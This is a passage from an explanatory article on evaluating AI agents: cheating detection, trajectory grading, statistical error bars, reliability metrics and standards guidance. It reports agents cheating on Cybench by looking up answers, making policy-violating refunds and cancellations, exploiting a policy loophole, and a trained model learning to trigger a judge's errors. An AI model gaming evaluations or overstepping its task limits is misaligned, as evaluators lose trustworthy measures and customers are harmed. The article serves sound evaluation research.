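Invalid passes are harder to handle. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* suggests discarding them if they are rare, and having a judge automatically mark them as failures if they are common. Discarding them can make the pass rate too high if agents cheat mostly on tasks they cannot solve, while marking them as failures can make it too low, because an agent that took a shortcut might have solved the task without it.

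The Cybench experiment shows how large the second error can be. When Kouremetis and colleagues added a plain instruction not to look up the answer, the share of trials with attempted cheating fell from 33.0 to 18.6 percent, and the share of clean passes rose from 26 to 36 percent. Claude Opus 4.8 went from 8 clean passes to 20, so it could evidently solve many of the challenges on which it had cheated. A sterner instruction that threatened automatic failure cut attempted cheating to 8.5 percent of trials, but eight models still had passes that involved cheating.

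The better remedy is therefore to close the loophole, state the rule and run the trials again. CAISI now runs its coding evaluations offline. In cybersecurity evaluations, it lets agents install software and visit approved sites, because its transcripts showed agents using the internet for legitimate tasks such as installing packages and reading documentation. It also advises evaluators to state only the rules they mean to enforce. Its old CVE-Bench prompt, for example, banned looking up any further details of the security flaw, even though CAISI considered it reasonable for agents to download and inspect the program's source code.

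Evaluators should settle these rules before they see the scores, and check passes as carefully as failures. Evaluators disappointed by a score tend to look for broken tools and refusals, as Dubois and colleagues did, and each one they find raises the score, but they have less reason to look for invalid passes when they are pleased with a high score.

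## Scoring the steps an agent takes (2025 and 2026)

Grading only the outcome doesn't show whether a refund agent checked the customer's identity before issuing a refund. It also gives the same score to a success that took five steps and one that took fifty, and to a failure at the first step and one at the last. In 2025 and 2026 evaluators tried many ways of grading the steps, and researchers began to test whether the scores were useful.

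### Matching tool calls to a reference path

The simplest method compares the agent's tool calls with a reference path, a list of calls that the test's designer wrote in advance. For the refund test, the path might be to verify the customer's identity, read the order, issue the refund, and send a confirmation.

Google Cloud's *Evaluate Gen AI agents*, the documentation of a commercial testing service, describes several ways to compare an agent's calls with a reference path. Exact match requires the same calls in the same order. In-order match requires every reference call in the right order but allows extra calls. Any-order match also allows extra calls, and the reference calls can come in any order. Precision is the share of the agent's calls that appear in the reference path, and recall is the share of the reference calls that the agent made.

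Suppose two agents handle the refund for the broken blender. Agent 1 reads the order, verifies the customer's identity, checks the policy, issues the refund and confirms it. Agent 2 reads the order, issues the refund, and only then verifies her identity and confirms the refund.

| Check | Agent 1 | Agent 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | fail | fail |
| In-order match | fail | fail |
| Any-order match | pass | pass |
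| Precision | 4/5 | 4/4 |
| Recall | 4/4 | 4/4 |
| Rule: identity verified before refund | pass | fail |

None of the five path measures gives Agent 1 a higher score than Agent 2, and precision gives it a lower one because it took an extra step to read the policy. Agent 2 would have paid a stranger, but only the rule in the last row ranks it below Agent 1.

In-order matching fails Agent 1 because it read the order before the identity check. If the shop forbids its staff to open a customer's records before that check, the failure is correct. Otherwise, the agent fails only because the designer happened to list the steps in that order. Path matching therefore suits procedures with a fixed order. Google, which makes the ADK toolkit for building agents, recommends it for such workflows and for regression tests, which check whether an update has changed the agent's tool calls. LangChain, whose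 software offers both path matching and judges, gives similar advice and notes that matching is fast and inexpensive.

### Grading the product or the path

Anthropic advises that it is often better to grade what an agent produced than the route it took, because agents often find valid routes that the designer missed. Listing every valid route is seldom practical. If an agent can do three lookups in any order before the refund, there are six valid routes, and with five lookups there are 120.

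A fixed outcome can punish an unexpected solution too. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking task in τ²-bench because it had found a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the customer a better result than the one the test expected. (The airline might prefer the expected one.)

But grading only the final result can miss policy violations along the way. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) cites a study of τ²-bench's airline tasks by Rabinovich and colleagues, which found that 8 to 17 percent of the calls that changed the database broke the policy even when the final database was correct. A shop that cares about its identity check therefore has to look at the steps too. Several methods do this without requiring the agent to follow one route.

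One approach is to give a judge the reference path only as an example. In the *Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026), the judge checks whether a plan would reach the goal, respect the constraints and use each result only after obtaining it. The judge does not count a departure from the reference path as an error. People identified 54 plans that were correct but different from the reference, and Gemini 3 Pro agreed with their grades on 92.6 percent of them.

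Another approach is to specify effects and let the agent choose how to achieve them. *DynamicMCPBench* (2026) gives each task a set of checkpoints. Code checks that the agent called any one of several interchangeable tools with suitable arguments, that required values appeared, that any steps with a required order followed it, and that the agent avoided forbidden actions. Agent 1 would pass such a test. The method still depends on the designer to foresee the alternatives, and only 15.5 percent of the 4,651 checkpoints that require a tool call accept more than one tool.

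Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Final Answer*, do without a reference path. Their method, TRACE, which they first published in October 2025, collects every tool call and its result in an "evidence bank" and asks a judge three questions about it:

- Which pieces of evidence were necessary for the final answer? Efficiency is the number of necessary pieces divided by the total.
- Does the evidence collected so far support what the agent wrote at each step? The hallucination score is the share of steps where it does not.
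- When a tool failed, did the agent try a sensible alternative? This measures adaptivity.

To test TRACE, Kim and colleagues planted unnecessary steps, unsupported statements and tool failures in correct trajectories. Compared with showing the judge the plain trajectory, the evidence bank raised the accuracy of efficiency verdicts from 86.1 to 94.6 percent with Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, and from 55.7 to 70.5 percent with Llama 3.1 8B. The gains for detecting hallucinations were smaller, and on a second dataset the larger judges hardly improved. Planted errors may be easier to spot than the errors agents make on their own.

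Under TRACE's definition of efficiency, a judge could class the shop's identity check as unnecessary, because the sentence "your refund is done" follows from the refund tool's result alone. An agent that skipped this safety step would then score higher on efficiency than one that did it.

### Rules about what must not happen

A trace rule is code that searches the transcript for a forbidden pattern. To enforce the shop's rule, the code finds each refund call and looks for an earlier identity check. The check must have succeeded, or an agent could pass by running one that failed. It must also concern the customer whose order the agent refunded. The rule does not restrict any other steps, so an agent can take an unusual route and still pass.

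Rules catch only the faults their author anticipated. *trajectory-judge* (2026) checked 400 trajectories with eight rules about step order, amounts, identity and similar matters. The rules caught every fault of four types and no faults of the other two types.

Rules and judges can also disagree about which trajectories are bad. *AgentLTL* (2026) compared a rule that checks whether an agent's answer is grounded in its tool results with a judge that read the same 1,917 transcripts. They agreed on 77.6 percent of them, but Cohen's kappa was only 0.09, because both rejected most answers and would often have agreed by chance. The rule accepted 20.9 percent of answers and the judge 6.4 percent. These figures imply that only about 2.5 percent passed both. The judge was therefore not simply stricter, since more than half of the answers it accepted had failed the rule.

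For safety requirements, an evaluator can use code checks and then a judge. *ScopeBench* (2026) tests whether agents stay within the limits of an assignment when breaking them would help them reach the goal. If code can prove a violation, the trajectory counts as a violation regardless of the judge's verdict. The judge decides only the remaining cases, and to find a violation it must name the tool call and the limit that the call crossed. A forbidden call counts as a violation even if it returns an error, but considering a call without making it does not.

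This arrangement keeps a judge from overruling proof, but it doesn't stop the judge from flagging violations that never happened. In *PROBE* (2026), a project that trains a model to provoke policy violations in other agents, two people reviewed a sample of the judge's verdicts on four policies. For one critical policy, none of the flagged violations was real, and for another, only 18 percent were. In one training run, flagged violations of the first policy rose from 133 to 302, while a fixed rule that checked for data changed without the customer's confirmation found none. The model had learned to trigger the judge's mistakes. A fixed rule is safer than a judge when the requirement is precise enough to write as a rule.

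### A judge, a rule and an end-state check on the same trials

Im compared these kinds of grader on 2,160 trials of τ²-bench's airline and shop tasks, with GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini as the agents. A GPT-4.1 mini judge read each transcript twice and returned the same verdict 98.2 percent of the time. But it agreed with the benchmark's end-state scoring on only 56.2 percent of trials. In nearly all the disagreements the judge was more lenient, passing 929 of the 1,007 trials that end-state scoring failed.

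To find out which was right, two people labelled 120 trials without seeing any grader's verdict. End-state scoring matched their labels on whether the agent had handled the task correctly an estimated 82 percent of the time, compared with 58 percent for the judge, which was consistently too lenient.

In 11 of the 120 trials, the agent changed the database when it should have refused, for example by cancelling a reservation against the airline's policy. These conversations often ended politely, and the judge passed 10 or 11 of the 11, depending on whether it had the policy and the full transcript. Im also tried stronger judges and a simple trace rule, which checks whether the database changed when, and only when, the task called for it. In the table, the judges had full transcripts, and a wrong decision means that the agent made a change when it should have made none, failed to make a required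 change, or made the wrong one.

| Grader | Forbidden changes passed (of 11) | Wrong decisions caught (of 53) | Fully correct trials failed (of 55) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 10 | 6 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini with the policy | 11 | 7 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 34 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with the policy | 0 | 51 | 40 |
| Trace rule | 0 | 24 | 2 |
| End-state scoring | 0 | 40 | 9 |

The rule's perfect score in the first column is less impressive than it looks. The rule used the benchmark's answer key to determine whether a task called for a change, and Im counted a trial among the 11 only if the agent had made a change that the key did not call for. This is exactly what the rule detects, so it could hardly have missed one. The second column is a fairer test, and there the rule caught fewer than half of the wrong decisions. Most of those it missed were changes that the task did call for but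 the agent got wrong, such as a refund of the wrong amount.

Tasks outside a benchmark have no answer key. Im suggests that a company could record, for each type of request, whether a change should follow. That would work for questions about opening hours, which should never alter an order, but not for refund requests, because the agent has to work out whether a refund is owed from the delivery date and the state of the goods. The company would need to encode the refund conditions.

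Using a better model as the judge helps, but giving a judge more information can make it worse. With the policy in its prompt, GPT-5.6 Sol, the stronger judge, caught every forbidden change but wrongly failed 40 of 55 correct trials. An evaluator could use this setup to select trials for people to read, but not to estimate a pass rate.

Answering "compliant" every time would have matched 69 percent of the human labels for compliance with the policy as a whole, and no judge, rule or end-state check did better. The two people also agreed poorly on this question, with a kappa of 0.31 even after they had met to settle their criteria. These results support rules for particular forbidden actions, but give little reason to trust a single score for policy compliance.

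### What a trajectory score adds to the outcome

Before using a judge to score every trajectory, an evaluator already knows the outcome and cost of each trial. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Endpoint-Conditioned Process Value*, asked how much a judge's score adds to that information. They studied 1,255 trajectories in which small Qwen models wrote tests for known bugs in Python projects.

The agents could see only whether their test ran and failed on the faulty code, as it should. Yan and colleagues also had each project's real repair, which neither the agents nor the judges saw. A good test had to fail before the repair, pass after it, and still fail after an unrelated change to the code. Of the 722 tests that ran and failed on the faulty code, only 208 were good, because most failed for reasons unrelated to the bug. Tests with the same visible outcome therefore often differed in quality,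 and a trajectory score could help explain that difference.

Yan and colleagues measured prediction by AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUC is the probability that the score ranks a randomly chosen trajectory that produced a good test above a randomly chosen one that did not, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

The visible outcome and the cost together had an AUC of 0.826. Adding scores from the largest judge, Qwen3-32B, raised this to 0.876, a gain of 0.050 (95 percent interval 0.013 to 0.095). This means about five more pairs in every hundred were in the right order. Four smaller judges, with 4 to 14 billion parameters, added between 0.014 and 0.023, and none of these gains was distinguishable from zero. Letting the 14-billion-parameter judge reason first did not change that. In a second model family, Gemma 3 27B added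 0.049, and the smaller models in that family added almost nothing. TRACE's combined score also added nothing. The study did not use a frontier model as a judge, so it does not show how much the best current judges would add.

The gain also depended on the agent. It was 0.110 on trajectories from the weakest agent, whose visible outcomes were least informative, and 0.012 on those from the strongest.

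Yan and colleagues conclude that simple counts can replace most of what the judge contributes, but their figures support this less well than they seem to. Once the predictor had eight counts, such as how many files the agent read and how often it ran its own test, adding the judge raised the AUC by only 0.020. But without the judge, the counts raised the AUC only from 0.826 to 0.827. If they held the same information as the judge's scores, they should have raised it about as much as the judge did without the counts, which was to 0.876. Using both gave a lower AUC of 0.847. More likely, the extra variables made the predictor less accurate on projects it had not seen. The counts are still worth recording because they take little effort to collect.

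A trajectory score can help a team decide which trials to inspect, but this study gives almost no support for using one to choose between attempts. If a team discarded the half of the tests with the lowest predicted quality, it would keep 97.1 percent of the good tests with the judge's help and 93.3 percent without it. When the task was to choose the best of several attempts at the same bug, the judge improved the choice by only 0.006.

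A judge should not be given the outcome if its score is meant to measure the agent's steps. When Yan and colleagues told Qwen3-32B whether the test had run and failed, the AUC of its score alone rose from 0.728 to 0.831, largely because the judge could repeat that information in its score.

### Partial credit for failed trials

Anthropic recommends partial credit for tasks with several components. A support agent that identifies the problem and verifies the customer but fails to issue the refund is better than one that fails immediately, though a pass rate counts both as failures.

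Qin, Yin and Wang (2026) automated this in *Grounded Checklist Partial Credit for Agent Skill Trajectories* for SkillsBench, a benchmark that tests whether written instructions called skills help agents. A language model turns each task's description and official tests into a checklist before it sees any trajectory. A second model marks each item "yes", "no" or "cannot tell" from the transcript, and the score is the share of "yes" marks among the items marked "yes" or "no". In one task, three failed trials scored 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9. The third had apparently met all nine requirements, but the official test rejected the file it saved, which Qin and colleagues counted as a failed tenth item.

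Adding up milestones can hide a serious violation. If the checklist is the four steps of the refund path, an agent that skips the identity check and pays a stranger scores 3/4, while one that verifies the customer, reads the order and then gets stuck scores 2/4. Qin and colleagues therefore also report whether a trial violated any item at all. The shop could go further and give zero to any trial that includes a forbidden step.

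The checklist scores separated official passes from failures somewhat better than a single overall score from the same judge model (AUC 0.689 against 0.619), although the 95 percent interval for the difference just included zero. When people preferred one of two trajectories on the same task, the checklist scores matched their preference 73 percent of the time, compared with 61 percent for the overall score.

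Qin and colleagues then compared trials with and without a skill. Both trials failed in 879 pairs. With the skill, the checklist score was more than 0.10 higher in 20.9 percent of these pairs and more than 0.10 lower in 18.7 percent. They interpret these differences as effects of the skills that a pass rate doesn't capture. But ordinary variation between two trials of the same agent would also produce gains and losses in about equal numbers. To separate skill effects from this variation, an evaluator would have to run several trials with the skill and several without it.

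Partial credit works only if the transcript shows whether the agent met each requirement. On Terminal-Bench, 69 pairs of one successful and one failed trial were compared, and the successful trial scored higher in 40 pairs and lower in two. On SWE-bench Verified, 58 of 74 pairs tied because the judge could not decide 42 percent of the items. Only the hidden tests could distinguish a correct repair from one that merely looked correct. Checklist scores can therefore help developers see how far a failed trial got, but they would be a poor basis for ranking agents on SWE-bench.

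### Steps and cost on successful trials

When two agents both succeed, the evaluator can compare how many steps, tokens or dollars they used. These counts show which agent used less, but not how much either wasted, since a hard task may need many steps. *DetourBench* (2026) uses small, fully specified environments so that a search program can compute the minimum number of tool calls each task needs. Efficiency on a successful trial is that minimum divided by the number of calls the agent made. If the refund takes at least four calls, Agent 1, which made five, scores 0.8.

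Five models attempted 25 tasks three times each. All five solved the same eight tasks every time, so their pass rates on those tasks were identical, but their efficiency on each one differed by 0.07 to 0.19. On a task that required at least 15 calls, Claude Opus 5 averaged 17.0 and GLM-5.2 averaged 21.7. Neither model repeated a call or made an invalid one. GLM-5.2's extra calls fetched valid but irrelevant material, so a metric that counted only repeated and invalid calls would have given both models the same score.

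The size of these gaps does not show how common such differences are, because most tasks had to separate the models by success or cost to be included in the benchmark. The minimum also gives the search program an advantage, because the program knows in advance which of several similar records is the right one, while an agent may have to open two to find out. A score of 0.8 therefore does not necessarily mean that a fifth of the calls were careless.

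An agent's efficiency can also affect its pass rate. DetourBench stops a trial at one and a half times the minimum number of calls. Of the 99 failed trials, 95 ran out of calls, 47 of them within two calls of the goal. Some of those agents might have succeeded under a looser limit. Only two trials failed because of an irreversible wrong decision, which more calls could not have fixed.

These results support using efficiency as a second measure for agents that already succeed. Efficiency and success should not be combined into one ranking. GLM-5.2 had the lowest success rate of the five models, but it was slightly more efficient than two of the others on the tasks that every model solved at least once. An efficiency score also needs a minimum that includes the mandatory steps. DetourBench does not let an agent finish without the required evidence, so an agent cannot improve its score by skipping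 it.

### Finding the step that went wrong

To repair an agent, developers need to know which step caused the failure. Often it isn't the step with the error message, because an agent may recover from a failed tool call, and a misunderstanding at step 5 may do no visible damage until step 30. Models have done poorly at this kind of diagnosis. According to *Parsing the Stream* (2026), the best model on TRAIL, an earlier test of finding errors in transcripts, scored only about 11 percent.

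*Lightweight, Rubric-Guided Trajectory Evaluation for Production AI Agents* (Phan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes LiteTrajEval, a tool that needs one judge call per trial. Fixed rules first mark steps whose output looks like an error or a warning. The tool then shortens the transcript to 50,000 characters, cutting ordinary steps first, and a judge lists the steps where the agent seems to have gone wrong, with reasons.

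LiteTrajEval was tested on 73 failed trials in which people had marked the failing steps. With GPT-5 mini as the judge, it located about 83 percent of the marked failures to within three steps on general assistant tasks and 82 percent on τ-bench's shop tasks, counting only trials in which it reported a problem. AgentRx, a method that makes several calls per trial, located 45 and 59 percent with the same model. LiteTrajEval cost $0.42 for the whole set, compared with $2.46 for AgentRx, and took about a ninth of the time.

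One of the shop trials shows why the judge is necessary. A customer wanted to cancel a garden hose but keep the rest of her order. The agent told her this was possible and then cancelled the entire order. The cancellation tool worked correctly, so there was no error to find. The fixed rules alone flagged only 31 percent of the failed shop trials.

The test did not penalize extra guesses, so a judge that lists more steps has a better chance of landing near the right one. For the garden hose, LiteTrajEval listed steps 31, 33 and 35, and people had marked step 33. All 73 trials were failures, so the results do not show how often the tool would report a problem in a trial where nothing went wrong. The results support using the tool to diagnose known failures, but not to decide which trials failed.

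Shortening a transcript can remove information needed to judge it, a problem Im found in a different experiment. A model that checked database changes before the agent could make them received only the first 800 characters of each tool result. In one trial, the order's status appeared at character 950, and the model rejected a legitimate change five times because it could not confirm the status. LiteTrajEval is less likely to make this mistake because it selects passages that seem relevant instead of always keeping the beginning, but it can still cut a line needed for the evaluation.

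Diagnosing many trials can show which errors tend to accompany failure. In *From Features to Actions*, Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026) had a judge mark violations of several behavioural criteria in transcripts from τ-bench's airline tasks and AssistantBench, without telling it which trials had succeeded. Inconsistent state tracking, such as losing track of what the agent had already changed, was 2.7 times as common in failed trials as in successful ones. This is a correlation, and hard tasks may cause both the confusion and the failure. A developer can test whether poor state tracking contributes to failure by changing how the scaffold stores the state and rerunning the same tasks.

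## What has to be reported with a score (2024 to 2026)

In 2024, developers usually published each benchmark result as a single number and bolded the highest, often without testing whether its lead could be due to chance. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treated an evaluation as an experiment whose tasks are a sample from a much larger set of possible tasks. He recommended publishing a standard error with every score and comparing two models task by task, as the shop did with its two prompts. He also showed that the usual standard error is often too small because it assumes the tasks are independent.

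### Related tasks

Benchmark designers often write tasks in groups. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a model that misunderstands a passage will probably get several of its questions wrong. A clustered standard error allows for this. If every group has *m* tasks, and the scores within a group have a correlation of *ρ*, it is the ordinary standard error multiplied by

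√( 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ* ).

Miller's general formula also works for groups of different sizes. When he applied it to results from Anthropic's models, the standard error on DROP rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points. On MGSM, which has 250 maths problems, each in ten languages, it rose from 0.86 to 1.62 points. By the formula above, that implies a correlation of about 0.28 between versions of the same problem. The correction was smaller on RACE-H, another reading test, where the standard error rose from 0.46 to 0.51 points.

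Suppose the shop made its 200 refund tasks by writing five versions of each of 40 real cases, with different prices, dates and tones of voice. At a pass rate of 80 percent, the ordinary standard error is 2.8 points. With a correlation of 0.2 between versions, the clustered standard error is 2.8 × √1.8, or 3.8 points. If all five versions of a case always gave the same result, the shop would in effect have only 40 tasks, and the standard error would be 6.3 points. A reader therefore needs the number of cases as well as the number of tasks.

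### What repeated trials can and cannot do

Repeating each task reduces one part of the uncertainty and leaves the other alone. Let *B* be the variance between tasks, meaning how much the agent's true chance of success differs from one task to the next. Let *W* be the variance between trials of the same task, averaged over all the tasks. With *n* independent tasks and *K* trials of each, the standard error of the pass rate is

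√( (*B* + *W*/*K*) / *n* ).

For 100 tasks with *B* = 0.15 and *W* = 0.05, one trial per task gives a standard error of √(0.20/100), or 4.5 points. Ten trials per task reduce it to √(0.155/100), or 3.9 points, and further trials would hardly change it. Running the same 1,000 trials on 1,000 different tasks would give a standard error of 1.4 points.

But writing 900 more tasks is a lot of work, and repeating each task helps more when *W* is large. In one of Miller's examples, the chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the tasks, so *W* is twice *B*, and running four trials per task instead of one cuts the variance in half.

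Some evaluators set the temperature to zero to make results more stable. Miller advises against this unless they want to know how the model behaves at that setting. In the example with evenly spread chances, suppose each question has only two possible answers. At temperature zero the model always gives its more likely answer, so it either always gets a given question right or always gets it wrong. *W* falls to zero, but *B* triples from 1/12 to 1/4. The standard error of a single run stays the same, and repeats can no longer reduce it.

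An evaluator can use the same reasoning to decide how many tasks to collect. Miller calculated that it would take 969 questions to detect a 3-point difference between two models 80 percent of the time, with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm. This assumes the models' scores have a correlation of 0.5 and don't vary between trials. But he used 1/9 for the variance of the difference, when it should be 1/12. The corrected number is 727, still more than the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified or the 89 in Terminal-Bench 2.0.

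None of these statistical methods are new. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing evaluation results, implements methods that are decades old. According to its documentation, it fills a gap because general statistics packages had these methods but could not directly read the output of the lm-evaluation-harness or HELM.

### Accuracy on these tasks and on others like them

A pass rate can estimate two different quantities, which Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (February 2026) call benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3). Benchmark accuracy is performance on the specific questions in the benchmark, and generalized accuracy is performance on all the questions that could have been in it.

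Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy can have the same estimate but different uncertainty. For benchmark accuracy the tasks are fixed, so *B* drops out and the standard error is √(*W*/(*nK*)). In the example with 100 tasks, that is 2.2 points with one trial per task and 0.7 points with ten. For generalized accuracy, the standard errors are 4.5 and 3.9 points. Two agents can therefore differ clearly on a benchmark while the evidence that one is better on similar tasks remains weak.

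The shop needs benchmark accuracy for its regression suite, which is a fixed set of tasks, and generalized accuracy for choosing an agent for next month's customers.

Keller and colleagues estimated generalized accuracy with a generalized linear mixed model. In its simplest form, this statistical model gives each language model an ability *a* and each question a difficulty *d*. The probability *P* of a right answer then follows from

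log( *P* / (1 − *P*) ) = *a* − *d*.

When ability and difficulty are equal, *P* is one half. The method treats the difficulties as random draws from a bell-shaped distribution and estimates that distribution from the results. Averaging *P* over the distribution gives the expected accuracy on new questions of the same kind.

Tests of the method covered 22 frontier models and three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite. NIST's *New Report*, an overview of the work, states that the mixed model gave similar accuracy figures to a plain average but often had narrower confidence intervals. The narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions, for example about the shape of the distribution, and evaluators can check only some of them.

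The method also estimates how much of the variance is between questions and how much is within them. The models averaged about 83 percent on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one with word problems about tables and one about whether arguments are logically valid. Each table problem tended to have the same result every time, with more variation between questions, whereas results on the same logic problem varied more. An evaluator with money for more trials should therefore gain more by repeating the existing logic problems and by adding new table problems.

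### Four measures of an agent's reliability

A small standard error means that the evaluator has estimated the pass rate precisely, but it doesn't show whether the agent behaves the same way each time or can predict when it is likely to fail. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) borrowed four such properties from aviation, nuclear power and other industries where failures are dangerous. They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on GAIA, a set of 165 tasks for general assistants, and on the 26 τ-bench airline tasks without known faults. Each agent attempted each task five times.

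| Property | What the measures compare | Main results |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | outcomes, steps and costs over five runs of a task | outcomes often changed; agents chose similar actions but in a different order |
| Robustness | accuracy under altered conditions with normal accuracy | most models coped with tool faults and new data formats; many did worse when the instructions were reworded |
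| Predictability | the agent's stated confidence with its results | recent models were better calibrated; their ability to tell successes from failures improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA |
| Safety | the agent's actions with a list of constraints | recent models broke fewer constraints; wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation |

For a task that the agent passes in a share *p* of its runs, outcome consistency is (2*p* − 1)². It is 1 if every run has the same result and 0 if half of them pass. An agent that passes four runs out of five scores 0.36. Five runs make agents look more consistent than they are. An agent whose true chance of success is one half should score 0, but with five runs it scores 0.2 on average. Outcome consistency scores can therefore be compared only between agents with the same number of runs.

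Robustness is accuracy under the altered conditions divided by normal accuracy, capped at 1. Rabanser and colleagues measured predictability by asking the agent after each task how confident it was. Predictability matters to the shop because an agent that recognises its doubtful cases can pass them to a person.

The safety score is 1 minus the product of how often an agent breaks a constraint and how serious the violations are. Suppose one agent commits a violation of medium severity (0.5) in 10 percent of trials, and another commits one of the highest severity (1.0) in 5 percent. Both score 0.95, so the score doesn't show which agent's violations are more severe. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score so that good averages cannot hide rare disasters, but the safety score can hide them too. The shop should therefore list its serious violations individually.

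Their main finding is that overall reliability improved only slightly in 24 months, while accuracy rose much more. The way reliability was scored may partly explain this. Most models were already close to the maximum on two of the three robustness measures, which left little room to improve. The consistency score also penalizes agents that reach the right result by a different valid route each time, and larger models, which know more routes, were often no more consistent than smaller ones. The separate results are more useful than the overall score, and they suggest that better accuracy does not guarantee more consistent outcomes. These results come from only two benchmarks, with one scaffold for each, and the agents ran at temperature zero where the provider allowed it.

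### Being right every time

Models without tools can be unreliable too. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models simple questions, such as how many of the coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The benchmark has 136 families of four closely related questions. Each model answered every question six times, from which they estimated how often it would answer a question correctly four times out of four. The strictest score, family pass^4, is the chance that a model answers all four questions in a family correctly four times each, 16 right answers in all.

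| Model | One attempt | Same question, four attempts | All four questions, four attempts each |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 are less than 7 points apart on a single attempt and 29 points apart on the strictest score. Some widening is unavoidable because one mistake in 16 attempts fails the whole family. If GPT-6.2 Astra had an independent 97.8 percent chance of being right on each attempt, it would get all 16 right only 70 percent of the time. It did much better because it tended to fail the same few questions every time. Across all models, about half the shortfall came from questions a model never got right and half from questions it got right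 only sometimes.

These figures overstate how often the models fail at ordinary easy questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of their test models had got wrong. People made mistakes too. Four people attempted the first question in each family, and all four were right on only 86 of the 136. The benchmark is good evidence that models with similar accuracy can differ a lot in consistency, but it does not estimate how often a chatbot will fail a customer.

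The study also shows how to report failures other than wrong answers. Of 5,823 failed attempts, 95 percent were wrong answers, 3 percent were refusals, 2 percent ran out of output tokens and 0.1 percent were errors in the evaluation harness. Kelly and colleagues count all of these as failures but also publish scores that exclude the last three kinds. Refusals alone lowered Claude Opus 5.5's strictest score from 67.4 to 63.0 percent, and readers who would not count refusals can use the higher figure. Kelly and colleagues also state each model's reasoning effort, which raised Gemini 4 Carbon's strictest score from 63.1 percent at low effort to 80.5 percent at high effort.

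Agents were left out so that the results would reflect the models and not their tools or scaffolds. Running each of four wordings four times would still be a reasonable test for an agent whose customers phrase the same request in different ways.

### What official guidance asks for

NIST published a draft guide to automated benchmark evaluations, AI 800-2, in January 2026. The announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, says the guide is voluntary and covers agents as well as language models. A final version had apparently not appeared by July, when the International Network's guide still cited the draft.

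The draft asks evaluators to quantify uncertainty, to consider publishing results for individual tasks as well as totals, and to limit their claims to what the evidence supports. It describes releasing transcripts as an emerging practice. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), which draws on the work of Rabanser and colleagues, supports all this but objects that the draft treats repeated trials mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. The comment argues that evaluators should require repeated trials for agents, because they show whether an agent fails on the same tasks each time or unpredictably. A team can find and fix consistent failures much more easily. The comment also notes that the draft does not mention asking an agent how confident it is. Its recommendations promote the group's own measures, but repeated trials are useful whichever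 measures an evaluator prefers.

In its guide, which is also advisory, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science asks evaluators to keep the full logs of both the tested model and the judge, and to record the model version, the provider, the exact version of the code and all the settings. If they adjust prompts or settings to get the best performance from a model, they should record every change and, as a starting point, hold out 20 to 30 percent of the tasks for the final score. They should also report any signs in the output that the model had identified the task as a test, since it may behave differently in real use.

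The guide does not cover agent evaluations, although the Network says many of the practices apply to them. The guide refers readers to other publications on scaffolds, isolated environments and reliability, including the NIST draft and the study by Rabanser and colleagues. It also excludes the interpretation of results, so it mostly covers what to record.

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice has more legal weight. As the Network notes, Appendix 3 of the Code's safety and security chapter requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Signing the Code is voluntary, but the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, to evaluate them whether or not they sign.

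For the refund agent, internal validity would mean the agent passes because it does the task, not because of leaked answers or a faulty grader. External validity would mean the results also hold for real customers. Reproducibility would mean another team with the same agent, tasks and settings could get the same pass rate, within the margin of error. The Code does not apply to a shop that only builds an agent on someone else's model. These three requirements also do not specify how many trials an agent needs or which of its steps to check.

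NIST has since published two more drafts, on other subjects. TEVV-Athlon, which NIST (2026) announced in August, is a general framework for assessing AI systems in real use, with agents as one kind among many. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) concerns how much AI improves a person's ability to do a task. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the US government's current name for AI.)

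### A report for the refund agent

Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) write in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that a claim that a system is reliable needs a definition of failure, a description of the conditions in which the system will operate, and evidence. They add that the evidence applies only to the configuration tested. A team that changes the model, the prompt or a tool has to retest whatever the change could affect.

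The table shows a report on the refund agent that meets these requirements, with invented figures. The shop has closed the loophole that let agents find the right amounts, repaired the payment service and rerun all the trials. "Yes" in the last column marks a line that an evaluation of a model or prompt would not need.

| Line | Entry for the refund agent | Agent only |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | decide whether the agent may refund up to $100 without human review | |
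| Definition of failure | wrong final database, or a refund without an identity check | |
| Model and prompt | exact model version, full prompt, reasoning effort and other settings | |
| Scaffold and tools | version of the scaffold; each tool and what it may change | yes |
| Environment | fresh test database for each trial; version and instructions of the simulated customer | yes |
| Limits | 30 steps and 10 minutes per trial; reserved and maximum memory | yes |
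| Dataset | 200 tasks, five versions of each of 40 cases; none used to adjust the prompt; no refund due in 60 | |
| Trials | five per task, 1,000 in all | |
| Check of the outcome | code compares the final database with the target | yes |
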